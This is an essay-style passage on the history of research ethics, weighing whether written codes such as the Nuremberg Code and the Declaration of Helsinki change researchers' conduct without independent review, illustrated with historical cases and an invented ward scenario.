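# Do written ethics principles change what researchers do when no one independent reviews their work?

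## Principles, procedures and independent review

Research ethics is the set of standards for how scientists should treat the people they study. Most of its best-known documents date from the years after the Second World War, when judges, medical associations and governments began to publish codes for experiments on people. The codes cover what a doctor must tell a subject, how much risk is acceptable and when an experiment has to stop. Writing a code is easier than getting busy researchers to follow it, and people have long disputed whether codes do much without someone to apply them. The dispute is still relevant because hospitals, universities and, more recently, AI companies often respond to public worry by publishing principles without naming anyone to check that they are followed.

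People use the phrase "ethics rules" for three different things. A written principle is a published statement of how research ought to be done, such as "the subject must consent", and includes no means of putting it into practice. A documented procedure states in writing who must do what, and when, to apply the principle to a particular study, such as which form the investigator (the researcher who designs and runs the study) fills in, who signs it and where the copy goes. Independent review is a judgment on a particular study by people who do not run it and do not gain if it goes ahead. In hospitals and universities, a review committee makes this judgment. Americans call the committee an institutional review board, or IRB.

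*Final Report on Charge III* (1973), by Katz, Brown and colleagues, clearly distinguished principles, procedures and independent review in its assessment of American protections for research subjects. The government had requested the assessment after the exposure of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which United States Public Health Service (PHS) investigators left Black men in rural Alabama untreated. The report described review committees as the first arrangement to apply codes to concrete cases, by a definite procedure and with independent scrutiny of each proposal. Some form of review can also come before a code. From 1946 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of the PHS that funds most of its research, sent outside grant applications to panels of scientists. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, found that nobody ever required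 those panels to use any particular set of ethical principles.

### The Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki

Three American judges issued the Nuremberg Code in August 1947, at the end of the trial of 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. In *Fifty Years Later*, Shuster (1997) divides its ten points into eight that bind the investigator and two that give power to the subject. Under the eight, the experiment must promise useful results that no other method would give, be based on animal experiments, avoid needless suffering, and carry no more risk than the importance of the problem justifies, and the scientist must be ready to stop it if injury or death looks likely. The other two are the first, which requires the subject's consent, and the ninth, which lets the subject end the experiment.

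The Code's first and longest point is about consent. The subject must have legal capacity, be free from force and deceit, and know enough about the experiment's purpose, methods and hazards to make an "enlightened decision". The judges gave whoever "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" a personal duty to make sure of this. None of the ten points requires a committee or a form. In the terms used here, the Code is only a principle, and according to Shuster no nation has adopted the whole of it as law.

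Part of the reason may be that its drafters thought the code described existing practice, which would have given them little reason to ask for a way of enforcing it. Andrew Ivy, the American physiologist who advised the prosecution, testified that his version of the principles mirrored what everyone in medical practice already understood. But under cross-examination he conceded that the American Medical Association had drawn up its principles specifically for the trial.

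The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) was milder. It described its standards as "only a guide to physicians all over the world" and divided research into two kinds. Where the research was also meant to treat the patient, the doctor should obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". Where it had no therapeutic purpose, the doctor had to explain its nature, purpose and risk and obtain consent, as a rule in writing. This first version did not require review by a committee either.

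The revised *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) introduced an independent committee, to which investigators were to send each protocol, the written plan of a study, for "consideration, comment and guidance". A doctor who thought it essential to do without consent had to give the committee the reasons. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2000) added "where appropriate, approval". Later versions dropped "where appropriate", and the current *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) calls for approval before research begins and gives the committee the right to suspend ongoing research. But the Declaration is still a written principle, so a hospital without a committee can violate it and continue its research unless someone else intervenes.

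In an AI safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it will test its systems for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks raise the same difficulty as research codes, because the company that wrote the framework usually also runs the tests and decides whether to release the system.

### Independent of whom, and with what power

"Independent" can mean that reviewers do not run the study, do not work for the institution where it takes place (which may want the grant and the prestige), or owe nothing to whoever is paying. The World Health Organization's *Standards and Operational Guidance for Ethics Review of Health-Related Research* (2011) covers all three, stating that policies should protect the committee from anyone who "sponsors, conducts, or hosts" the research. Under this guidance, researchers may attend to answer questions but must leave the room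 for the decision, the head of the institution may not sit on the committee, and at least one member must have no connection with the organisation doing the research. Members also need protection from retaliation, for example when a junior member votes against a senior colleague's trial.

American law requires less independence. The federal regulation, published in the eCFR, requires a board to have at least five members, only one of whom must come from outside the institution. Members may not help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. A board that just meets this standard is independent of the investigator, but four of its five members can come from the institution.

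GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, uses "independent" for boards that are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research. Those boards reviewed 25 percent of the research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, and private equity firms have invested in them. Senator Warren's office (2023) presented the report as evidence of conflicts of interest in this market. That is a politician's reading, but the concern seems fair, because a board outside the research institution can still depend on money from the customers who buy its reviews.

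Review is binding if a refusal stops the work, and advisory if the researcher, or the researcher's boss, may ignore it. The NIH offers an early example of advisory review. When it opened its research hospital, the Clinical Center, in 1953, it set up committees to consider unusually hazardous research. Katz and colleagues describe this as a requirement of prior approval, but Frankel's more detailed account makes it look weaker. The committees made recommendations, and the director of the NIH had the final decision. The central committee saw all studies on healthy volunteers, but saw studies on patients only if someone referred them.

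Today's American boards have much firmer powers. They can approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or suspend it later, and officials of the institution may overrule an approval but not a refusal. A single reviewer using the fast-track procedure can approve a low-risk study, but only a full meeting can refuse one. The effect of these powers also depends on enforcement. In 1973 Katz and colleagues complained that the government could not act effectively when institutions disregarded its policy. The United States now has about 2,300 boards. The office in the health department that oversees research protections told GAO that it aims for three or four routine inspections a year, while the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug trials, averaged 133 a year.

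### One rule on one ward

Suppose a department of medicine adopts the rule "obtain the subject's consent". Hale, a doctor in the department, wants to try a new ulcer drug on twenty patients in her ward. High doses of the drug damaged the livers of some dogs.

With only the principle in place, Hale reads the rule and agrees with it. On her morning round she tells each patient that she would like to try something new for the ulcer, and they nod. She doesn't mention the dogs because she thinks her dose is too low to matter. One man is feverish and anxious, so she starts him on the drug, intending to explain later. If someone asked her at the end of the year whether she obtains consent, she would say yes and believe it. The rule does not define consent, and nobody else knows what she said at the bedside.

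Now the department adds a procedure. Before the first dose, the investigator must complete a form that names the drug, states that it is experimental and lists the known risks. The patient signs it in front of a nurse, and a copy goes into the chart. Hale now has to write something under risks, which reminds her of the dogs. The feverish man is in no state to sign, so she must either wait or leave a gap in the record that anyone could find. But she still chooses the words, and can write "possible mild liver changes". She also decides whether the form applies at all, and if she regards the drug as treatment, she won't use it. The patients depend on her for their care and sign what she hands them. Katz and colleagues described this problem when they wrote that consent was too often obtained "in form alone and not in substance", and the system they were describing already had committees.

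Under binding review, Hale must send her plan to a committee before she gives anyone the drug. A pharmacologist asks for the dog data and wants weekly blood tests. A retired schoolteacher from the town cannot follow the consent form. A lawyer wants a doctor from outside the study to ask for consent, since patients find it hard to refuse the person treating them. The committee rejects the first version, and Hale begins six weeks later with a lower dose, a clearer form and no patients with fever. She could have ignored the committee's objections if the review had been advisory, and the committee might not have raised them if its members had all been junior doctors in her own department.

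The committee reviewed a document, however, and none of its members was at the bedside. American boards have the authority to observe the consent process or send someone to do so, but they are not required to use it. Hale could still hurry through the form or enrol a patient whom the committee had excluded. The review also meant that any patient whom the drug would have helped waited six weeks for it.

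If Hale would have told every patient about the dogs without any rule, her patients hear much the same thing in all three versions. Procedures and committees can only improve the conduct of people who would otherwise have fallen short, and those people may be a minority. Katz and colleagues cite interviews by the sociologist Bernard Barber and his team, who concluded that most biomedical researchers seemed to hold to high standards while "a significant minority may not". An average over all researchers could therefore miss a large change among that minority.

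### Measuring conduct

The easiest way to find out what researchers do is to ask them. Katz and colleagues assumed that researchers would minimise the ethical problems in their own work. If so, an admission of bad practice is fairly strong evidence and a claim of good practice is rather weak. The answers also depend on what researchers mean by their words. In 1963 two doctors had cancer cells injected into patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. Frankel records that the doctors told the patients about an experimental procedure but did not mention the cancer cells. A doctor in that position could truthfully report on a questionnaire that the patients had known about the experiment.

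Outsiders can count consent forms, and a missing form is informative, but a signed one shows only that a patient signed. Published papers are useful because researchers wrote them for other purposes and anyone can reread them decades later. However, it is hard to tell from them whether researchers changed what they did or only what they reported. Since 1975 the Declaration of Helsinki has included a clause that journals should not accept reports of research that departs from its principles, so a rise in the number of papers mentioning consent may come from authors learning what editors want.

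Interviews with subjects come closest to showing whether consent was real, because they can reveal what a patient understood. But patients forget, and an interview a year later may not distinguish a sick person who never took in the explanation from one who never heard it. People care most about harm, but it is a poor measure of consent. Serious injuries are too rare in most studies to compare one hospital with another, and sick patients often get worse anyway. A researcher can also wrong patients without injuring them, such as by including them in an experiment they were never told about.

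These difficulties are still unsolved. GAO reported in 2023 that the two responsible agencies had not assessed how well review boards protect subjects, in part because no validated measures existed. It suggested peer audits, mock protocols, and surveys of board members, investigators and participants. After the agencies met with experts, GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but noted that the health department had not put any new approach into practice.

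### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a perfect measure of researchers' conduct would not show what changed it. Frankel's chronology of the American case shows how many events fell within a few years. Senate hearings on the drug industry opened in December 1958. In 1962 Congress passed a law that made consent mandatory in tests of experimental drugs. The Brooklyn injections took place in 1963 and reached the press early in 1964, the Declaration of Helsinki followed that June, and in 1966 the PHS made committee review a condition of its grants. Public spending on medical research and the number of experiments on people were also growing fast. If consent improved between 1960 and 1970, a historian could credit the code, the scandal, the drug law or the committees, and the dates alone would not show which was responsible.

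Comparisons between institutions with and without ethics codes can be biased in either direction. Institutions that adopt a code early may already have been careful, which makes the code look more effective than it is. Or they may adopt it because something has gone wrong, which makes institutions with codes look worse than those without. Katz and colleagues leaned toward the second explanation for the profession as a whole, taking the growing number of codes as a tacit admission that researchers could not be relied on to regulate themselves.

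A comparison in which only principles, procedures or independent review changed, while the other two stayed the same, would help. American policy accidentally produced something close to this, since the NIH's Clinical Center had written procedures from 1953, but the NIH set none for the outside researchers it funded until 1966. The comparison is imperfect because the Center recruited leading researchers, and most of its healthy volunteers belonged to religious sects that treated taking part as a form of service, so neither the doctors nor the subjects resembled those of an ordinary hospital. Randomly assigning hospitals to ethical review would remove that problem, but a health service seems very unlikely to withhold review from half its hospitals.

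Shuster points out that the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki served as models for the American regulations that now require review boards. If so, a code that changed nothing on the wards in 1950 may have changed a great deal by 1980 through review boards, which its drafters never mentioned. A study comparing researchers shortly before and after a code appears would miss that effect, and a study conducted thirty years later could not easily separate it from the effects of other changes during that time.

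## Arguments for and against relying on written principles

### Beecher's defence of professional judgment

Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesiology, did more than almost anyone to publicise bad practice in American medical research, but he opposed most attempts to regulate it. In a memo to a Harvard research committee in February 1958, he argued that the ethical questions were "much too complex" for rigid rules in most cases. A year later, in an article that Frankel quotes, he wrote that rules for experiments on people would usually do more harm than good. According to *Beecher Reconsidered* (2019), he protested in 1961 when the US Army put the Nuremberg Code into its contracts. In 1962 he joined other well-known scientists in warning that a legal requirement of informed consent would "cripple" American medical research.

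In a 1959 book, Beecher called it immoral to run a dangerous experiment without the subject's knowledge and permission. But he thought medicine was sometimes too complicated for patients to understand what they were agreeing to. In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), which described 22 ethically doubtful studies, he named informed consent and a conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator as the two main safeguards, and he considered the investigator more reliable.

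A decent argument for that ranking is that the investigator usually knows more about the risks than anyone else and is often in the room when something goes wrong. In the invented case of Hale and her ulcer drug, a good doctor would notice at once that the feverish man was too ill to take in an explanation, which no form could show.

However, Beecher's own evidence counts against relying on investigators. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* (Harkness, Lederer and Wikler) describes a 1965 speech in which he told journalists that apparent breaches of ethics in experiments were "almost, one fears, universal". He admitted that past work in his own laboratory could have been criticised too. The historian David Rothman, quoted in the magazine Proto (2011), thought the most important conclusion of Beecher's 1966 article was that such practices "represented the mainstream of science".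 If that is right, many of the investigators Beecher wanted patients to rely on were running studies like the ones he criticised.

Beecher's partial reply was that most of the breaches came from thoughtlessness and carelessness, and few from contempt for patients. He withheld the researchers' names from his article and told the English physician Maurice Pappworth that he wanted to prevent criminal proceedings against them. If carelessness was the main cause, publicity and better teaching might be enough. But careless people often don't notice their own carelessness, which is some reason to have a second person read the plan. From 1956, Beecher's own medical school required several levels of review for research on its students, though not for research on other adults.

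### The Livingston report

Similar doubts about rules influenced policy at the NIH. James Shannon, its director from 1955 to 1968, asked an official, Robert Livingston, to find out how institutions approved research on people and to suggest controls. Livingston submitted his group's report, which Frankel quotes, in November 1964. The group found no generally accepted professional code, an unclear legal position and "conspicuous differences" between institutions over what was acceptable. It still advised the NIH against writing a code, which it thought would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research. It said any general guidelines should come from a body outside the federal government.

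These costs are plausible. A researcher might drop a study that the code did not clearly allow, or spend months waiting for a ruling. Researchers might also choose questions that the code made easy and neglect, say, childhood diseases because children cannot consent, though this distortion is harder to see. Officials at the time also saw a research grant as money without conditions, so controlling how a scientist used it looked like interference with scientific freedom.

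The 1962 drug law required consent but let doctors omit it if they judged it unfeasible or against the patient's interests. The PHS's review requirement followed. In 1970 the NIH awarded more than 11,000 research grants, and slightly over 30 percent of them involved human subjects. So the rules did not cripple American medical research, though Beecher and others had feared they would. But the totals do not show which studies researchers abandoned or never proposed, and that was closer to what worried the Livingston group.

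The group's own findings are a bigger problem for its advice. If the profession had no agreed code and institutions differed widely on what was acceptable, leaving the matter to professional judgment made a patient's protection depend on the hospital.

### Katz's criticism of codes

A defender of written principles could answer that the profession only needed to agree on a good code. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale and led the 1973 assessment of federal protections, doubted that this would be enough. In a 1969 article that Katz and colleagues quote, he argued that codes have to be short, and that without commentary, readers will interpret a short code in many different ways. He also argued that because codes describe ideal practice, they "invite judicious and injudicious neglect". A doctor who cannot fully meet an ideal learns to make exceptions. Some are sensible, such as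 giving emergency treatment to an unconscious patient, but a one-line rule does not help him distinguish these from exceptions made for convenience.

The Tuskegee study shows how much a short standard can leave open to interpretation. By 1973 federal policy required committee review of any activity that went beyond "established and accepted" methods of meeting the subject's needs. Katz and colleagues asked when penicillin had become an established treatment for the men in the study, and whose acceptance counted. Doctors disagreed about the drug's value for late syphilis, so two honest readers of the standard could have given dates several years apart.

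Katz also complained that the codes disagreed with each other. He and the lawyer Alexander Capron compared the Declaration of Helsinki with the American Medical Association's 1966 guidelines. Only Helsinki had a clause allowing subjects or their guardians to withdraw at any time, and only the American guidelines limited research on children and mentally incompetent people to cases where competent adults would not be suitable subjects. These are gaps more than contradictions, since a researcher could satisfy both documents by following the stricter one on each point. But a researcher who enrolled children for convenience could cite Helsinki, and one who discouraged subjects from leaving could cite the American guidelines. Neither document explained the differences, and nobody was responsible for resolving them.

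Katz wanted to keep principles. His group proposed a national board that would write more detailed policies and publish important decisions, so that standards could develop case by case, as the common law does. The group thought that vague standards were a problem for review committees too. Each committee worked alone and had to answer questions that other committees had already faced. Katz's criticism is therefore a reason to add interpretation to a code, but it doesn't show that adding a committee is enough.

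### Shannon's objection

A longer and clearer code might answer some of Katz's objections, but Shannon's main objection would hold even for a perfect code, because it concerns who applies the code.

Shannon told Frankel about a surgeon at a university hospital who had transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone there. Shannon thought the operation was unlikely to help the patient or produce new scientific information. He had also seen a problem in the NIH's own hospital, where he said investigators too often described a procedure as safe because doctors had already used it on patients with a particular disease. Those earlier uses were experiments that had not gone through the careful review given to research on healthy volunteers, because the NIH had decided that it would be intrusive to interfere between doctor and patient.

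In September 1965 Shannon told the National Advisory Health Council, which advised the PHS, that a doctor doing research may be unable to judge the ethics of his own plan objectively, because his aim is partly or wholly to gain new knowledge, whereas in ordinary medicine it is to help the patient. He concluded that the investigator's peers should discuss such plans before the research began. A 1967 statement from the White House's Office of Science and Technology similarly said that it would be unrealistic to expect investigators always to be as vigilant about their subjects' welfare as about the productiveness of their own research.

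Beecher's appeal to the conscientious investigator does not fully answer Shannon, who was not accusing researchers of bad character. A kind and honest doctor can still underestimate a risk when a promising result depends on it. Hale may have done this when she decided that her dose was too low for the findings in dogs to matter.

Shannon later told Frankel that he had found Livingston's view of the NIH's responsibility "wholly unsatisfactory". As he remembered it, the report's position was, in effect, that a scientist's conduct within his own institution was no concern of the PHS. This was a harsh summary, since Livingston had included four recommendations from outside advisers, one of which was that the NIH give special consideration to grant applications involving human subjects. In January 1965 Shannon agreed with all four in principle. But he thought the first, which called for a professional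 group to write a statement of principles, gave the NIH no means of acting. He also wanted a broader group to write the statement, one that represented society's ethical and legal interests as well as the profession's.

Shannon and Livingston held similar views on the value of a detailed federal code. Shannon told the Council that earlier codes suited the specific circumstances that had produced them and did not apply generally. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), however, argues that the judges did not intend the Nuremberg Code only for the case before them. Still, the NIH's experience supports Shannon's practical point. In the late 1950s it considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or something like it, and an official recalled that the effort failed largely because no single code could cover all biomedical experiments equally well. Dael Wolfle, a member of the Council, thought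 national rules would be either so vague that they needed a lot of interpretation or so specific that they tried to cover every kind of study.

Beecher thought that the investigator should decide what a general principle meant in a particular case, while Shannon and Wolfle wanted the investigator's colleagues to share the decision. The disagreement depends on how well people judge plans that they hope to carry out. Colleagues are also biased, though less so, when they want the institution to win the grant.

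### Deterrence

Whether a code needs someone to enforce it also depends on why researchers break rules. One explanation is that they do so when it pays. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard version of this idea in a 1968 article on crime. Let G be what a researcher gains from a breach, p the chance that someone detects it, and F the penalty if they do. A researcher who cares only about these things will break the rule when

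G > p × F.

Suppose Hale would save four weeks by not mentioning the dogs, because several patients would refuse if they knew and she would have to replace them. If the hospital found out, the damage to her career would be as bad as losing 100 weeks of work. What she does then depends on the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty. The numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Penalty (weeks) | Expected penalty (weeks) | Does a four-week gain exceed it? |
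|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1% | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Code, and a committee that reads plans | 2% | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Code, and a committee that also interviews patients | 10% | 100 | 10 | No |
| The same committee, with a mild penalty | 10% | 20 | 2 | Yes |

With the heavy penalty, staying silent brings an expected loss once the chance of detection exceeds 4 percent, the gain divided by the penalty. With the mild penalty, the threshold is 20 percent. Real penalties could be mild. After the Brooklyn cancer-cell injections, the state authorities censured the two doctors and put them on probation.

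If researchers decide this way, a code with no means of enforcement should have almost no effect, because it changes none of the three quantities. The one exception is the risk of a lawsuit. Frankel cites a 1959 conference report which predicted that courts would use the standards of reputable organisations to judge whether doctors had conducted research properly. A code could therefore make an injured patient's lawsuit easier to win, which would raise the expected penalty even if no committee existed.

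The formula also leaves out part of what binding review does. A committee that refuses a dose prevents the breach, however much Hale would have gained from it. The committee's effect depends on the chance of detection only at the bedside, where it is absent.

Deterrence does not easily explain good behaviour. If fear of being caught were the only motive, everyone in Hale's position would stay silent, because the chance of detection is 1 percent. Yet Barber's interviews suggested that most researchers behaved well under a policy with little enforcement. Some may have overstated how well they behaved, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were breaking the rules.

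### Norms and self-image

Another explanation is that most people dislike thinking of themselves as someone who deceives patients. Call the cost of that discomfort m. The researcher now breaks the rule when

G > (p × F) + m.

Suppose Hale's discomfort at staying silent is equivalent to losing two weeks of work. With only a code, the expected penalty adds one week, for a total of three, which is less than the four weeks she gains by staying silent. If the department has her read the code aloud on the morning she enrols patients, and her discomfort rises to five weeks, the total becomes six. She then tells the patients about the dogs, although nobody is checking. If the effect wears off by the following month, she goes back to saying nothing.

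A code could discourage breaches by reminding researchers of something they already believe, which fits Beecher's view that most breaches came from thoughtlessness. It could also show them what their colleagues expect. Hale may assume that everyone in the department skips the awkward parts of an explanation, and a code signed by her seniors might correct her. But if she then hears the head of the department skip them on a ward round, she will probably trust that more than the code he signed. Codes should therefore work best in departments where most people already follow them, though those departments need them least.

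People can also protect their self-image by interpreting a rule loosely, as the Brooklyn doctors could have done with the duty to inform their patients. This makes Katz's complaint about vagueness more important, because a specific rule, such as "tell the patient about any harm seen in animals", is harder to interpret loosely.

If researchers behave ethically largely to protect their self-image, independent review could do some harm. Researchers who think of ethics as the committee's job may stop thinking about it, and may lose the discomfort that kept them from mistreating patients. This is perhaps the best reason to take Beecher's resistance to oversight seriously, but it is a guess about psychology that needs evidence.

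### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules and offices because funders, regulators and the public expect them to. Having a rule makes an organisation look legitimate whether or not the rule helps with the work. Since such rules often fit daily work badly, organisations keep the two apart, which is called decoupling. An organisation can do this without anyone lying, by leaving the details to its professionals, avoiding close inspection and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

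A hospital might adopt a consent code after a scandal elsewhere and mention it in grant applications, while its doctors go on talking to patients as they did before. The administrators believe the hospital has dealt with the problem, and the doctors believe the code describes what they already do. This account fits well with Katz and colleagues' complaint that researchers often obtained consent "in form alone."

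Decoupling is as much a worry for review as for codes. By 1973, more than 700 American institutions had set up committees to satisfy federal requirements, but an institution can set up a committee for appearance's sake as easily as it can adopt a code. Shannon hoped that committees would make institutions more deeply aware of the ethical questions. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an institution could meet the requirement without gaining that awareness.

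A gap between written principles and actual practice need not last, however. A nurse who sees Hale hurry through an explanation has a stronger complaint if the hospital has a written rule against this, even if it adopted the rule for show.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers' own answers cannot settle the matter, because all three explanations predict that most researchers will say they follow the code.

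A better test would introduce a code with no reviewer and no penalty, then ask patients what their doctors had told them. If codes work only through deterrence, the patients' answers should hardly change. If norms matter, the answers should improve, most of all soon after researchers have read the code, and more with a specific code than a vague one. If the hospital has adopted the code without changing how it works, its policies and forms will change but the patients' answers will stay the same.

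Another useful test would change only the chance of detection. Some departments would learn that an outsider will interview a random tenth of their patients and report any breaches to the funder, while others with the same code would be told nothing. If the inspected departments improved greatly but lost those gains when the interviews stopped, that would point to deterrence. If explanations were already good in both groups, or became worse after the interviews than they were before them, that would support the view that researchers behave well largely because of their self-image and that inspection can weaken this motive.

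Audits of paperwork are easier to run but harder to interpret. *Consent and discontent* describes an audit in Scotland of a random sample of projects that a review board had approved in the previous year. Of the 30 studies that had begun, six had no consent forms available and ten had improperly completed forms. These results are consistent with decoupling, since practice differed from what the board had approved, but also with deterrence if nobody had been checking the forms, and with simple carelessness.

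A better result at the next audit would not settle the question, because researchers who fear an inspection and hospitals that want to look respectable will both tidy up their forms. To tell the two motives apart, auditors would also have to inspect the conversations in which researchers explain risks to patients, with a real penalty for a bad result. Researchers who respond to penalties should then start explaining risks properly. In a hospital that cares mainly about appearances, managers would be more likely to announce the visits in advance, let doctors choose which patients the auditors meet, or file the findings without acting on them.

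## Historical cases of rules without independent review

Nobody ran tests like these on twentieth-century codes. Historians instead have a small set of cases, each with a rule, the researchers it covered and a partial record of what they did to their subjects. Each case depends on who had heard of the rule and who checked whether researchers followed it, because a rule that researchers never saw fails for a different reason from one they read and ignored.

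### The German guidelines of 1931

Germany had official rules on human experiments long before the Nuremberg trial, and the first set followed a scandal. In 1892 Albert Neisser, a professor of dermatology, injected nine female patients with serum from people who had syphilis, without their consent. Four of the women, all prostitutes, later developed the disease, though they may have caught it elsewhere. Newspapers took up the story in 1898, and in December 1900 a disciplinary court fined Neisser. On the same day, the Prussian government sent a directive to the heads of hospitals and clinics. It banned any intervention that did not serve diagnosis, treatment or immunisation, unless the patient was a competent adult who had been told about the possible harm and agreed. The head of the clinic had to authorise each such intervention.

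Dingwall and Rozelle (2011), in *The Ethical Governance of German Physicians, 1890-1939*, doubt that the directive did much. The neurologist Albert Moll complained in 1902 that it left enforcement to the clinic heads, some of whom were among the worst offenders. A commission assigned to look for breaches in published papers considered six cases, found them all harmless and stopped work in 1913.

By the 1920s the press and members of parliament were again accusing doctors of abusing patients, especially children. The Reich Health Council discussed the matter in March 1930. The Berlin chamber of physicians had proposed an official body to regulate experiments on people, but Friedrich Müller, a professor from Munich, told the Council that such a body would cause conflict, stifle research and put German medicine at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Another speaker, Alfons Stauder, thought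 the doctor's conscience would set the limits. Beecher made a similar argument thirty years later.

The Interior Ministry's fourteen-point guidelines of February 1931 followed Müller and Stauder. Doctors had to test new treatments on animals first where possible, keep risks in proportion to benefits, and obtain explicit, documented consent except in emergencies. They could not exploit a patient's poverty or experiment on the dying, and could experiment on minors only if the risk was minimal. Many commentators think the guidelines were stricter in most respects than the Nuremberg Code. The guidelines made the chief physician responsible and did not provide for independent review.

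Doctors covered by the guidelines probably knew about them, because anyone taking a job in an institution under the Health Council had to sign a commitment to follow them. Dingwall and Rozelle therefore regard the guidelines as something like a clause in an employment contract, which the employer would presumably have enforced. Their legal status is disputed. According to a note in *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931), an English translation, they stayed in force until 1945, while other historians treat them as recommendations.

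Under the Nazis, German doctors killed more than 1,000 people in concentration-camp experiments, despite Germany's 1931 guidelines on human experimentation. People often cite this as a dramatic example of a good code that failed to protect anyone, but it is weak evidence that independent review would have helped. The doctors worked for a state that wanted the experiments and would have chosen the reviewers. Ordinary hospitals might provide a fairer test of the guidelines, but only for the two years before the Nazis took power in 1933.

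Dingwall and Rozelle conclude that neither set of rules changed doctors' behaviour, because the profession did not share the values behind them. By the 1920s more and more doctors regarded incurable patients as a burden on the nation. This could mean that codes need legal force and an enforcement agency, or that an agency would also have failed because nobody had persuaded the doctors. Dingwall and Rozelle warn that the evidence is thin, and that later writers can easily pick the explanation they prefer.

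### The Defense Secretary's memorandum of 1953

The American case is less extreme, and what officials did with the rule is better documented. In the 1990s the US government set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate experiments it had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. The committee's 1995 report describes a February 1953 memorandum in which the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, adopted the Nuremberg Code's consent principle for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The memorandum, which the National Academies have reprinted, also required the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve each experiment in writing and inform the Defense Secretary. It was Top Secret, and the Pentagon did not declassify it until August 1975.

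Secrecy limited who could follow the rule. The Army released an unclassified version in June 1953, and in a 1954 statement its surgeon general extended the requirements to all research on "human volunteers". The Army sent this statement to its contractors as a "nonmandatory guide", though ACHRE found some evidence that the Army tried to make it a condition of at least some contracts.

The approval procedure also depended on someone deciding that a project was an experiment. According to an Army report summarised in the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), the Army submitted seven projects for approval in August 1953, five of them on nerve agents. It did not submit Operation TOP HAT, which it had labelled a "local field exercise". In that operation, members of the Chemical Corps took part in tests of decontamination methods for mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents. The soldiers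 had not volunteered and nobody had informed them. The Army's own investigators argued that the rules did not define which experiments needed approval, and that this loophole allowed "selective compliance".

ACHRE found that officials also seem to have applied parts of the rules to some experiments around the atomic bomb tests and not to others, but it could not determine why. The reviewer was the head of the service that wanted the results, and he saw only what his subordinates chose to send him.

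In 1947 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, set out consent requirements in two letters. The second, in November, required "informed consent in writing" from patients given substances that might be harmful. ACHRE found little evidence that anyone followed these requirements. Researchers at the AEC's own facilities kept asking what the policy was, so the letters had probably not reached them.

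The AEC backed its rule on radiation hazard with two levels of review. Any institution that wanted radioactive isotopes from the government for use in people had to set up a committee of at least three physicians or researchers with relevant expertise. An AEC subcommittee then reviewed the applications. ACHRE found that institutions widely adopted this system. The AEC controlled the supply of isotopes, which presumably gave researchers a strong reason to cooperate.

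The two rules are worth comparing because the same agency issued them in the same period, and researchers seem to have followed the one that came with committees. But the rules also differed in other ways. Doctors already accepted that radiation was dangerous, and the reviews protected hospital staff as well as patients. The committees did not enforce consent, so they did not help patients who had agreed to an experiment without understanding it. ACHRE also lacked enough evidence to say whether every institution followed the system.

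### The Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital

Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, wanted to learn how sick people's bodies reacted to cancer cells. In July 1963 he and Emanuel Mandel, the director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, arranged for patients there to be injected with live cancer cells. There were 22 patients, according to Beecher's 1966 article. The doctors told them about an experiment but did not mention cancer or ask for written consent.

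The injections broke the first point of the Nuremberg Code, which had been public for sixteen years. But the PHS, which helped fund the work along with the American Cancer Society, had no rule about consent for the outside researchers it funded. Nobody independent reviewed the plan. The first objections came from three young doctors at the hospital, who refused to give the injections because they thought the patients could not properly consent. A lawyer on the hospital's board then went to court to see the records.

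New York's Board of Regents, which licensed doctors, later found Southam and Mandel guilty of fraud or deceit and of unprofessional conduct. The censure and a year's probation do not seem to have harmed Southam's standing among his colleagues. According to ACHRE, the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and later president. Dingwall and Rozelle cite the criminologist John Braithwaite's argument that shaming people for breaking a norm works better than formal penalties, but only where the people around them share the norm. Perhaps Southam's colleagues thought he had been punished enough. They may also have thought that hiding the word "cancer" from frightened patients was ordinary medical tact, in which case the people best placed to enforce the principle of consent informally had not accepted it.

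The case also shows how little the funder, the PHS, could know about such problems. When a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defence, and the PHS refused. Frankel quotes a participant at the National Advisory Health Council's September 1965 meeting, who said the PHS would "look pretty bad" in court because it had no procedure for finding out that such a problem existed.

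A review committee could plausibly have prevented this by asking what the patients would be told, because the answer was embarrassing. But a committee of doctors who answered to Mandel might not have asked.

### Willowbrook

The doctors in Brooklyn had not claimed to follow a code in any detail, but the investigators in a later-disputed study of hepatitis did. In *The Willowbrook Letters*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Goldby, Krugman and colleagues (1971) disputed whether the study had met the World Medical Association's draft code, an early version of the Declaration of Helsinki.

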